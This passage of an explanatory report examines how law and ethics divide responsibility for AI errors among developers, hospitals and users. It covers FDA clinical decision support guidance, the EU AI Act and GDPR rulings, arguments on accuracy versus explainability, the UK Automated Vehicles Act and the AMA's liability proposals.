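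Wei and colleagues think the manufacturer could be solely liable if a system's explanation didn't match what the system did and misled a diligent doctor. The doctor would have to prove the mismatch, though, and researchers need access to a model's internals or many repeated runs to do that.

The model also gives developers a questionable incentive. According to Wei and colleagues, once a system is accurate enough to be certified, its manufacturer has more reason to improve explainability than accuracy, because explanations shift responsibility to the doctor. They recommend that regulators consider explainability when they certify diagnostic systems. Yet in the trial with 457 hospital clinicians, heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm done by a biased AI model. If courts assumed that such explanations let doctors catch errors, a radiologist would be fully liable, as she is with the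 AI Colleague, even though she knew little more than she would have with the Oracle.

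## What regulators require users to be able to check

Unlike courts, which divide a loss after harm occurs, regulators set conditions before a developer sells a system or a hospital starts using it. Some of these conditions concern the user's ability to check the output. In the United States, that ability can determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. The European Union regulates high-risk systems whether or not users can check them, but it requires developers and deployers to make human oversight possible.

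### The Cures Act test

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is normally a medical device, and its developer may need the FDA's clearance to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a measuring device such as an ECG machine.
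2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its developer intends it to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. A developer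 can keep its code secret but still has to explain the basis for the software's recommendations.

The FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

The FDA had revised the guidance on 6 January and made a small correction three weeks later. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

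The FDA reads the third criterion as covering lists of options but not a specific diagnosis or instruction. The main change is that the agency now says it does not intend to enforce its requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The revision also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged and still does not explain which decisions count as time-critical.

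A list of possible diagnoses leaves the choice to the doctor, but it may not help her catch errors. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment rejected it far less often if GPT-4 listed five diagnoses than if it gave only one.

### An alert, a scan reader and a language model

The criteria lead to different results for three kinds of software that a hospital might use:

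| Criterion | Drug-interaction alert | Brain-scan reader | Language-model adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met | Not met | Met if it receives only text |
| Medical information | Met | Not met | Met if it relies on accepted medical sources |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met | Not met if it gives a specific diagnosis | Met if it lists options |
| Basis open to review | Met if it shows its source | Makes no difference | Uncertain |
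| **Medical device?** | **No** | **Yes** | **Depends on the fourth criterion** |

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to a patient who takes warfarin. Software compares the two drug names with an approved drug label and warns the doctor that the combination can cause bleeding. The FDA says such alerts should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source so the doctor can easily check the warning.

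The scan reader analyses an image, so it fails the first criterion no matter how good its explanation is. The agency does not intend to enforce its requirements for software that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report and suggests a diagnosis from clinical guidelines. It does intend to regulate such software if it also analyses the images, as Aidoc's First Read does.

The language-model adviser is the hardest case. A model that suggests possible diagnoses after a doctor enters a patient's symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results resembles one of the FDA's examples of software it would not regulate, provided that the doctor can review the basis for the suggestions. In another FDA example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent and the doctor has time, but the tool is still a device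 because its developer doesn't adequately disclose which information from the patient's record it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables mattered most.

A general-purpose language model could fail for the same reasons. An AI adviser would have a better chance if it quoted a clinical guideline and showed which of the patient's results met the guideline's conditions, so that the doctor could check the guideline herself. A kidney-disease tool that the FDA accepts does this. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, and the FDA's recommendations don't include a test of whether they are.

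The same model would be a device if it raised an alarm about sepsis, which is urgent, or advised patients directly. The third criterion covers only advice to professionals, so a patient's ability to check the advice cannot exempt the software.

### Reviewing the basis without verifying the output

A doctor can review the basis of a recommendation without being able to verify it, because the developer's test results don't show whether the advice is right for her patient. In one of its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, if the software meets the other criteria. Nobody can check that estimate for an individual patient before the operation. Software that outlines a large bleed on a scan counts as a device, although a radiologist can check the outline against the image in seconds.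 The legal boundary therefore depends more on the type of input, the urgency and the documentation than on whether users can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

The fourth criterion protects doctors by giving developers a reason to disclose information they might prefer to keep secret. It also shifts some of the work of assessing software onto doctors. When the FDA clears a device, it examines the developer's evidence and publishes a summary, such as the one that gives the Annalise software's error rates. Exempt software skips that review, so the doctor may be the first person outside the company to assess it.

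Her hospital decides whether she has time to do so. Suppose she sees 20 patients a day and needs three minutes per patient to review the basis of the software's recommendation, which adds up to an hour. The developer can reasonably expect users to have that hour, and the software stays exempt even if the hospital doesn't schedule it. If she then follows bad advice and the patient sues, the developer can point out that it gave her everything she needed to review the recommendation.

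### The AI Act's chain of duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. The brain-scan reader would normally be high-risk under Annex I, and the German bank's loan tool under Annex III.

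Responsibility starts with the developer, who must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. In the preamble to the EU AI Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* presents this requirement as a response to opacity, since deployers need to understand a system to fulfil their own duties.

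The developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

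Article 14 requires people to confirm each output only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two competent people must then separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

The deployer, next in the chain, must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when AI assists in decisions about them.

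The German bank could not have named its loan consultants as overseers, because they had no authority to change a refusal. The hospital that schedules 40 scans in 80 minutes is a less clear case, because its radiologist has the competence, training and authority. A regulator could argue that time is part of the "necessary support", but the article does not mention time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

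Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can demand that a deployer explain a decision they believe harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, if the deployer used a high-risk system in making the decision and it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only systems listed in Annex III. A refused loan applicant could use the right, but a patient generally could not use it for a scan reader that is high-risk only as a medical device. Annex III does list systems for triaging emergency patients, so a patient might argue that it covers software that reorders an emergency department's scans.

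None of these articles imposes a duty on the radiologist personally, but they may still affect how a court judges her. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if the system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the developer's instructions.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of this chain does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

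| Duty | Loan tool (Annex III) | Brain-scan reader (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Competent overseers (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Generally does not apply |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but the right it grants may have little effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then. A court would have to decide whether anyone can use the right in the meantime.

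If a developer lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the developer can keep selling the same model. A private hospital that buys a scan reader in 2029 may therefore get one whose developer never had to design it for oversight under Article 14. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

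The developer's duties for medical devices may also shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection, and it can limit Articles 13 and 14 for those products. It can't limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would keep its duty to provide competent overseers. Under the Omnibus, such limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

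Since February 2025, developers and deployers of all AI systems have had a duty to address their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus weakened it. They must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The EU cited missing technical standards as a main reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has delayed overly demanding rules without fixing them.

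### When a score counts as the decision

People in the EU already have some rights to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 generally bars organisations from making solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them or a law authorises them. When an organisation makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

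An organisation might try to avoid these rules by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice limited this option in 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to give her a useful explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

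The test is therefore how much the human relies on the score. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) explains that an automated part of a larger procedure can count as the decision if it plays a determining role. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a threshold, the score probably determines those refusals, even though an employee confirms each one. If the employee regularly approves such applicants after looking at their circumstances, the lender can argue that she makes the decision.

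In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not.

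If the organisation claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see.

The two rulings would have helped the German bank's customers. Their loan refusals were fully automated, so they could have demanded the real reasons, and the reasons the consultants invented would not have satisfied the Court. Even with an opaque tool, the bank could have given them counterfactual explanations, such as the largest loan the tool would have approved.

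The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. AlgoSoc therefore expects it to matter mainly where the GDPR gives no such right, such as when a system advises an official who really makes the decision, or when the system uses no personal data.

### Explaining an opaque output to a patient

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI system finds a nodule on a lung scan. The system gives her a heat map and an 87% probability of cancer. When the patient asks, "why does the computer think it's cancer", she realises that she knows what the system concluded but not why.

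Ankolekar writes that the AI Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking such an explanation, but this is too broad, because Article 86 leaves out most AI systems that read scans. The GDPR may not help the patient either. Ankolekar points out that the doctor's oversight, which is supposed to protect the patient, can weaken her claim to an explanation because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the patient could argue that the system made the decision if the radiologist signs whatever it produces. But that case concerned credit, and it is unclear how courts would apply it to a diagnosis.

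The hospital could still meet most of these duties with an opaque system. To interpret the 87%, the radiologist needs to know what share of nodules with that score turned out to be cancer, which the developer can measure without understanding how the model works internally. To override the system, she needs authority and a reason of her own. If Article 86 did apply, the hospital could tell the patient that the software flagged the nodule and that the radiologist then examined its size and shape and recommended a biopsy because of its irregular edge. These would be the main elements of the decision if she really had made it that way.

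If she simply deferred to the system, the only honest explanation she can give is that it produced a high score and has a good record. This is accurate, but it gives the patient no medical reason to discuss or dispute. The stricter *Dun & Bradstreet* standard would be even harder to meet. A bank can rerun its tool with a different income to show an applicant how the result changes, but telling a patient which pixels would have lowered the cancer score would mean nothing to them.

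Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, its confidence level and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly, and what alternatives they have. The hospital can provide all of this without explaining the model's reasoning. This information may also be more useful to patients than such an explanation, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need to navigate care.

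### Whether oversight duties work

The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* objects that the law "assumes human oversight works". The experiments on automation bias showed that people often fail to catch errors. A law that requires oversight anyway may certify an ability that the overseers lack, which reassures the public and lets everyone else blame the overseers.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that asks its doctors only to validate or flag a system's suggestions. The clinic also gives each doctor more patients, so they soon approve nearly everything. Oversight then becomes a "hollow requirement" and the doctor becomes a "liability sponge", similar to the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

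Giorgetti and colleagues would keep oversight, but with training, enough time to evaluate outputs, and a workflow that gives doctors real control. Defenders of the AI Act can reply that its duties are a way to compel these changes. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee *effectively*, so proof that competent radiologists miss most of a system's errors is evidence against its design. A hospital also can't meet Article 26 by naming an overseer who lacks training or authority.

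This reply is convincing only if regulators measure whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily do so. An inspector can confirm that a manual warns about automation bias, but would find it much harder to establish that a radiologist is still aware of it at the end of a shift.

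Suppose two hospitals use the same AI scan reader. The first shows the inspector its training certificates. The second has tested its radiologists by mixing scans with known errors into their worklist. They caught 40% of the errors at first, and 70% after the hospital gave them more time. Only the second hospital knows how well its oversight works, but the Act sets no minimum catch rate, and an inspector who looks only at documents might pass both. The critics will probably be right if the missing technical standards require only documents, but the duties could improve design and staffing if tests like the second hospital's are required.

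Even a well-funded hospital can't give the doctor a way to check some individual outputs, such as a 10% risk that a bleed will grow. But she or a colleague can review a year of forecasts as a set and switch the system off if it has become unreliable. Article 14 also covers this kind of oversight, since it requires that people be able to monitor a system's operation and stop it. The hospital could meet the duty by giving someone the data, time and authority to do this, while having the doctor sign each forecast would add nothing.

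## When shifting responsibility to the user is acceptable

People often rely on advice they can't check, and usually nobody objects. When a laboratory reports that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, the doctor who ordered the test does not repeat the analysis. A family doctor who receives a radiologist's report rarely asks to see the images. Doctors rely on unverified advice like this every day without necessarily being at fault, but that does not mean they should bear the responsibility when the advice is wrong.

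### Accuracy before explanation

Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should not put explainability ahead of accuracy where medicine understands the causes poorly. In a passage Buijsman quotes, he says that doing so can harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed" or who undergo unnecessary tests. Suppose a hospital can buy a system that explains its findings and catches 85% of brain bleeds, or an opaque one that catches 92% with no more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients with a bleed, the first system misses 150 and the second misses 80. Unless the explanations help radiologists find at least 70 more of the missed bleeds, choosing the first system harms patients. But a hospital may not face this choice, because studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

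Medical history gives London's view some support. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that such heartbeats cause sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths. The doctors had a good explanation for why the drugs should work but lacked evidence about outcomes. Doctors using an accurate opaque system would have that evidence, even though they couldn't explain how the system reached its advice.

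Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defend a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism. They hold that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, so a doctor can trust a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system without knowing how the system arrived at it. Reliability depends on test performance, on how people designed, coded and maintained the system, and on whether its inputs make sense to experts. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well on a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality.

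Maya Krishnan (2020) adds that people don't need explanations to detect discrimination, because they can compare a system's results for different groups. Such a comparison could have exposed the bias against April, the rejected job applicant.

These arguments justify relying on a system, but they do not show who should answer for its errors. Medical laboratories, by comparison, test their machines against samples with known values and know many of the ways a result can go wrong. For example, red blood cells that burst during sampling release potassium and make the level look too high, so the laboratory checks for this and warns the doctor. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, it has to answer for the mistake, and few people would blame a doctor who had no reason to suspect it. The radiologist is worse off than that doctor because she seldom gets a warning about a particular scan and her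 signature makes her answerable for the system's errors.

The American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, asks for more than London does. Under its policy, clinical AI tools should come with safety and efficacy data and also with explanations that physicians can interpret and act on.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

Buijsman uses London's own standard, results, to argue for explanations. The philosopher John Rawls held that an imperfect procedure, such as a criminal trial, can be just if it reaches the right result often enough. Buijsman accepts this standard for the sake of argument, but points out that a hospital's results depend on the people who use the system and how the hospital corrects mistakes, as well as on the system's accuracy.

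Some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests, including the experiments with fake hotel reviews and recruiters. He also cites a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the firm BCG. Those who used GPT-4 did 40% better than those without AI on product innovation, but 23% worse on a business problem for which the model lacked important context. Brief training increased the shortfall on the business problem, which was 29% for trained consultants and 16% for untrained ones. This shows that people can follow bad advice, but London could reply that GPT-4 was not accurate at that task.

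An experiment by Spatola (2024) fits Buijsman's argument better. Participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its answers got worse. Hospitals face a similar risk when a developer updates a model or when scans start coming from a new machine.

Explanations can also help people correct mistakes afterwards. Someone refused a loan might object that the bank used false data, lacked some information or reasoned badly. For the first two objections she needs only a list of the data, but to dispute the reasoning she has to know what it was. Developers could use explanations to fix faults, though Buijsman admits this may be partly wishful thinking. Developers' main remedy is still to retrain the model on different data, which has effects that are hard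 to predict.

Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods barely improve people's decisions. He thinks this shows that the methods fail to explain, not that explanations are useless. That reply is hard to test, because any explanation that doesn't help could count as a failed one. However, he cites two studies in which explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check did reduce over-reliance. He also accepts that if an opaque system produces better decisions despite these problems, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

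### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman's solution is to give AI a role that leaves people able to explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the system. He describes three designs:

| Setting | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and further tests | Clinicians diagnose the patient from the test results |
| Breast screening | Reads each mammogram independently of the radiologist | One radiologist also reads it, and a flag from either leads to further tests |
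| Insurance claims | Pays claims that score above a threshold | An employee assesses all other claims without AI help |

The insurance design sensibly puts the cost of the system's errors on the company that set the threshold, which loses money if the system pays a false claim. A customer can lose money only when a claim is rejected by an employee, who can give their own reasons for the decision. The AMA has asked health insurers for something similar. Jesse Ehrenfeld told TechNation that its policy calls for reviews to include doctors and other professionals with the right expertise, because AI can lead insurers to refuse necessary care.

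The German bank could have used this design too. Its tool could have approved the clear cases and left the rest to the loan consultants, who would have had the power to approve them. The bank would have saved less work than it did by automating everything, but every refused customer would have met a consultant who knew the reason.

The designs also have weaknesses. The sepsis system may never suggest the test the patient needs, and the doctor could then clearly explain a wrong diagnosis. If only the AI flags a woman's mammogram, nobody can give her a medical reason for the referral, though the follow-up tests will show whether the referral was right. The insurance employee knows that every claim on her desk scored below the threshold, which may make her suspicious of valid claims.

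The approach also doesn't suit every task. A radiologist who reads the images before she sees the system's draft can explain her report, but then the draft saves her little time. If a doctor uses a forecast that only the system can make, she can't explain her decision without referring to the forecast.

### The interest in contesting a decision

Other philosophers argue that the people affected by decisions have a claim to explanations even if explanations don't improve the results. Kate Vredenburgh (2022) appeals to a right to informed self-advocacy. A loan applicant can look after her own interests only if she knows how to meet the bank's requirements before she applies and how to challenge a mistake after a refusal. Bram Vaassen (2022) similarly argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Seth Lazar (2024) argues that people who use AI to exercise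 power over others owe them explanations, even when the results are good.

Organisations can meet part of this demand without explaining individual outputs. They can publish what a system is for, how often it is wrong, which groups it disadvantages and how well human oversight works. Buijsman thinks this lets people challenge the use of the system as a whole, but it does not help an applicant show that the system was wrong about her. Under another proposal, she could suggest a different rule for separating approvals from refusals, and the bank would test it against its own. But if the bank doesn't know how its opaque tool separates the two, it will struggle to say how her rule differs.

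These arguments are most convincing where an institution has power over someone who could act on an explanation. A patient with a suspected bleed, by contrast, may be unconscious, and even if she isn't, she probably cares more about getting the right treatment than about contesting the reasoning behind it. She might reasonably prefer an opaque system that catches more bleeds. If it makes a mistake, she will want an investigation and compensation, neither of which requires the radiologist to be able to explain the output.

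### Welcome responsibility gaps

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people from tragic choices, in which every option does serious wrong. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to the last intensive-care bed. Danaher describes three ways people cope with such choices. The doctor can convince herself that the choice was not tragic, perhaps by finding a reason why one patient deserved the bed. She can leave the choice to a colleague, who then carries the burden, or she can choose and live with the result. Delegating to a machine puts less of a burden on people, because the machine feels no guilt. But people get this relief only if they accept that nobody is to blame for what the machine chooses.

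One objection is that managers who program the system to prefer the younger patient have still made the tragic choice, and have made it for every future pair. Danaher's view could still hold, since it may be easier for a committee to settle a rule in advance than for a doctor to choose between two people in front of her. Another objection is that the doctor's distress is useful, because the hospital may feel less pressure to add a bed if no doctor suffers over who gets the last one. The dead patient's family may also want someone to answer to them, though the managers can explain the rule even if nobody deserves blame for applying it.

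Danaher's argument covers few AI-supported decisions because it applies only to tragic choices, which have no right answer. Missing a brain bleed is a mistake, because there was a right answer. Even with a tragic choice, a doctor who has to sign off on the system's decision gets no relief, since she still has to live with it. So the argument can support taking responsibility away from users in some cases, but not giving them more.

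### Six conditions

These arguments, together with the earlier evidence from law, contracts and experiments, suggest six conditions for acceptably shifting responsibility to a user. The list is a synthesis that no single author proposes.

| Condition | Main source |
|---|---|
| The parties state the shift in advance, and the user freely accepts it | Di Nucci on delegation; Lang and colleagues on voluntarily taking responsibility |
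| The user has the means, time and authority to check the output or decline to use it | The control and knowledge conditions for blame; the EU's rules on human oversight |
| Someone has shown that the system is reliable for cases like this one | London; Durán and Jongsma |
| The user gains from the shift or has insurance against it | The developers who accept liability and spread its cost |
| Affected people keep a remedy | Vredenburgh and Lazar; the EU's ban on contracts that limit an injured person's claim |
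| Whoever can best reduce errors keeps a reason to do so | Calabresi's cheapest-avoider argument |

The condition about checking matches what clinicians accept. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed them about AI that renews prescriptions, as in a Utah pilot programme covering 192 drugs. They assigned more responsibility for harm to organisations than to individuals, especially if the system passed no cases to a clinician. They accepted more responsibility themselves when the system reported its uncertainty or passed them a case to review. These answers show what clinicians find acceptable, which may differ from what is fair to patients.

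#### Necessary conditions and substitutes

The last two conditions are necessary for any shift. The patient is not a party to the deal between the hospital and the radiologist, so those two have no right to bargain away her remedy. If only the developer can fix a fault but it loses nothing by leaving the fault in place, patients will continue to be harmed. Either liability or a regulator with the power to withdraw the product from sale could give the developer a reason to fix it.

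Checking and reliability can partly substitute for each other. A lawyer can safely use a research tool that often invents cases if she looks up every case. A doctor can reasonably use a forecast she can't check if someone has shown that such forecasts are accurate for patients like hers. A good track record can justify her reliance on the forecast, but it can't make her blameworthy for an error she had no way to find. Users are blameworthy only if they had the means to check the advice or a reasonable chance to decline it.

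Consent can't replace the means to check AI advice. A radiologist can't keep a promise to catch every error. Insurance can't replace those means either, because it pays compensation but can't restore her reputation or licence.

The financial cost is easier to shift. Suppose an independent radiologist agrees to sign drafts after a quick look, for an extra $20 per report. If 0.5% of the drafts contain an error that she misses, and one such error in 50 leads to a claim of $500,000, her expected loss is $50 per report. That is more than the extra fee, and a single claim could ruin her. If the hospital instead pays an extra $60 and insurance costs her $55, she comes out ahead, and the patient's compensation is secure. An opinion article published by KevinMD (2026) asks vendors for similar honesty about risk, including clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification".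 But money alone would not make the quick look safe for patients, so the hospital would also need evidence that the drafts were reliable enough to sign that way.

### The Automated Vehicles Act

British law on self-driving cars shows how a legislature can divide responsibility before accidents happen. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car to drive itself only if it meets safety standards, which ministers must set so that such cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and generally can't commit an offence through the way the car drives. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, takes responsibility for how the car behaves. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation.

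The user-in-charge keeps the duties she can perform. She must stay fit to drive, keep the car insured and make sure children wear seat belts. The car can signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time to do so and be able to deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. If she hasn't taken over by the end of that time, she can again be liable for how the car drives.

Injured people have a separate route to compensation. Under a 2018 law, if the car caused the accident while driving itself, its insurer pays them and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to find out why the software failed.

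The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. A manufacturer therefore can't sell such a car as self-driving and then blame the driver for not watching the road. No similar rule stops a radiology vendor from promising to halve reading times while requiring radiologists to check every draft in full.

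The Act satisfies most of the six conditions, but people who rarely drive may drive worse when the car asks them to take over, as Bainbridge's argument about fading skills would predict. Also, a driver who uses a feature not authorised under the Act, such as one that steers and brakes under her supervision, remains responsible throughout, even if the feature has made her inattentive. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet about how it works.

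Medicine would need a different dividing line for responsibility. A car can record whether it was driving itself, but a radiologist's signature on a draft report doesn't show whether they read every image or none.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for dividing liability when clinical AI harms patients. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, and criticises vendors' indemnity clauses. Its main argument, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), is that physicians should not be expected to stand between the software and the patient, because much of the development and deployment of AI is outside their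 control. As Tanner describes it, the AMA wants accountability to rest with the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

In November the AMA turned this into demands for legislation. As Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports, it wants federal and state laws to:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended;
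- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance;
- hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a specific product.

The protection for physicians depends heavily on the phrase "as intended". A vendor could defeat it by writing instructions that require the physician to verify every output, because she would not have used the product as intended if she skipped a check, even if the hospital gave her no time for it. If the instructions are lenient, a physician might escape liability for missing a large bleed that she could have seen at a glance, although she was the person best placed to prevent the harm. A law could avoid both problems by basing liability on what a competent physician could have checked with the same time and information.

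The protection might also leave patients worse off. If the physician is immune and the patient can't prove that the software was defective because it made no more errors than expected, neither the physician nor the developer has to pay. The insurance requirement helps only if the law also makes it possible to win a claim against the developer. Bettelheim mentions an Alabama wrongful-death case over a tool that screens for heart abnormalities, in which the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

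The AMA presents its framework as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation, but the proposals would also benefit its members. In a document about the White House's AI action plan, the AMA said it wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. This interest is no reason to reject the AMA's argument, which resembles Calabresi's, but it is a reason to check where the proposals go further than the principle, as the protection for physicians may. A speaker at one of the AMA's own panels took a stricter view, saying that physicians using AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and also called for mandatory transparency from developers, according to Medical Economics.

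Developers can object that they never see the patient, set the radiologist's schedule or choose where the hospital uses their software. If they had to pay for errors that hospitals could easily prevent, they would raise their prices. This objection is reasonable for errors that come from poor staffing, but not for faults in the model. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has so far made a narrower complaint to the FDA, opposing post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do that monitoring, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. The dispute affects liability too, since without monitoring nobody can show that a system is still reliable.

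Hospitals may also come under more pressure. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in JAMA, predicts that guidance from respected organisations will partly inform the standard of care. A physician could cite such guidance to argue that her hospital is responsible, even though the hospital might not have the staff or expertise to follow it.

### Four users

The conditions give different results for the radiologist, a lawyer who uses AI for research, a worker whose employer orders her to use a tool, and a consumer who reads an AI answer.

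| User | Can she check? | Can she decline? | Clear verdict | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Often, given time | Formally yes | Unfair to blame her if she has no time to look | Ambiguous findings and very accurate systems |
| Lawyer | Yes, for citations | Usually | Fair to blame her for citing invented cases | Relevant cases that the tool leaves out |
| Employee under orders | Depends on the task | No | Unfair to blame her for errors she could neither find nor stop | Errors she noticed but did not report |
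| Consumer | Rarely, on medical questions | Yes | Unfair to leave her with serious harm from a false medical answer | Minor errors and specific warnings |

#### The radiologist

A radiologist can fairly be held responsible for missing a large bleed if she has the images, enough time and the power to change the report. If she has 80 minutes for 40 scans and has to sign them all, it would be unfair to blame her, and the hospital should be responsible for its schedule. The malpractice risk that Bettelheim reported may also make her less free to overrule the system than she appears. A hospital that wants her to use her own judgement could promise to defend her whenever she records a good reason for overruling the system.

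The answer is less clear for very accurate systems. If fully checking every draft takes more work than it is worth, the hospital may reasonably ask a radiologist to check only the doubtful ones. The hospital should then state in each unchecked report that no radiologist checked it, and accept responsibility for those reports. Some radiologists and patients may still think that a signature on a medical report should mean a doctor has looked at the images. Error rates alone can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what patients are entitled to expect.

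#### The lawyer

A lawyer who uses AI for research meets most of the conditions. She chose the tool, it saves her time, she can look up each citation within minutes, and her client or a court can hold her to account. It is therefore fair to blame her for citing cases the tool invented in a filing, even if the tool's supplier promised accuracy.

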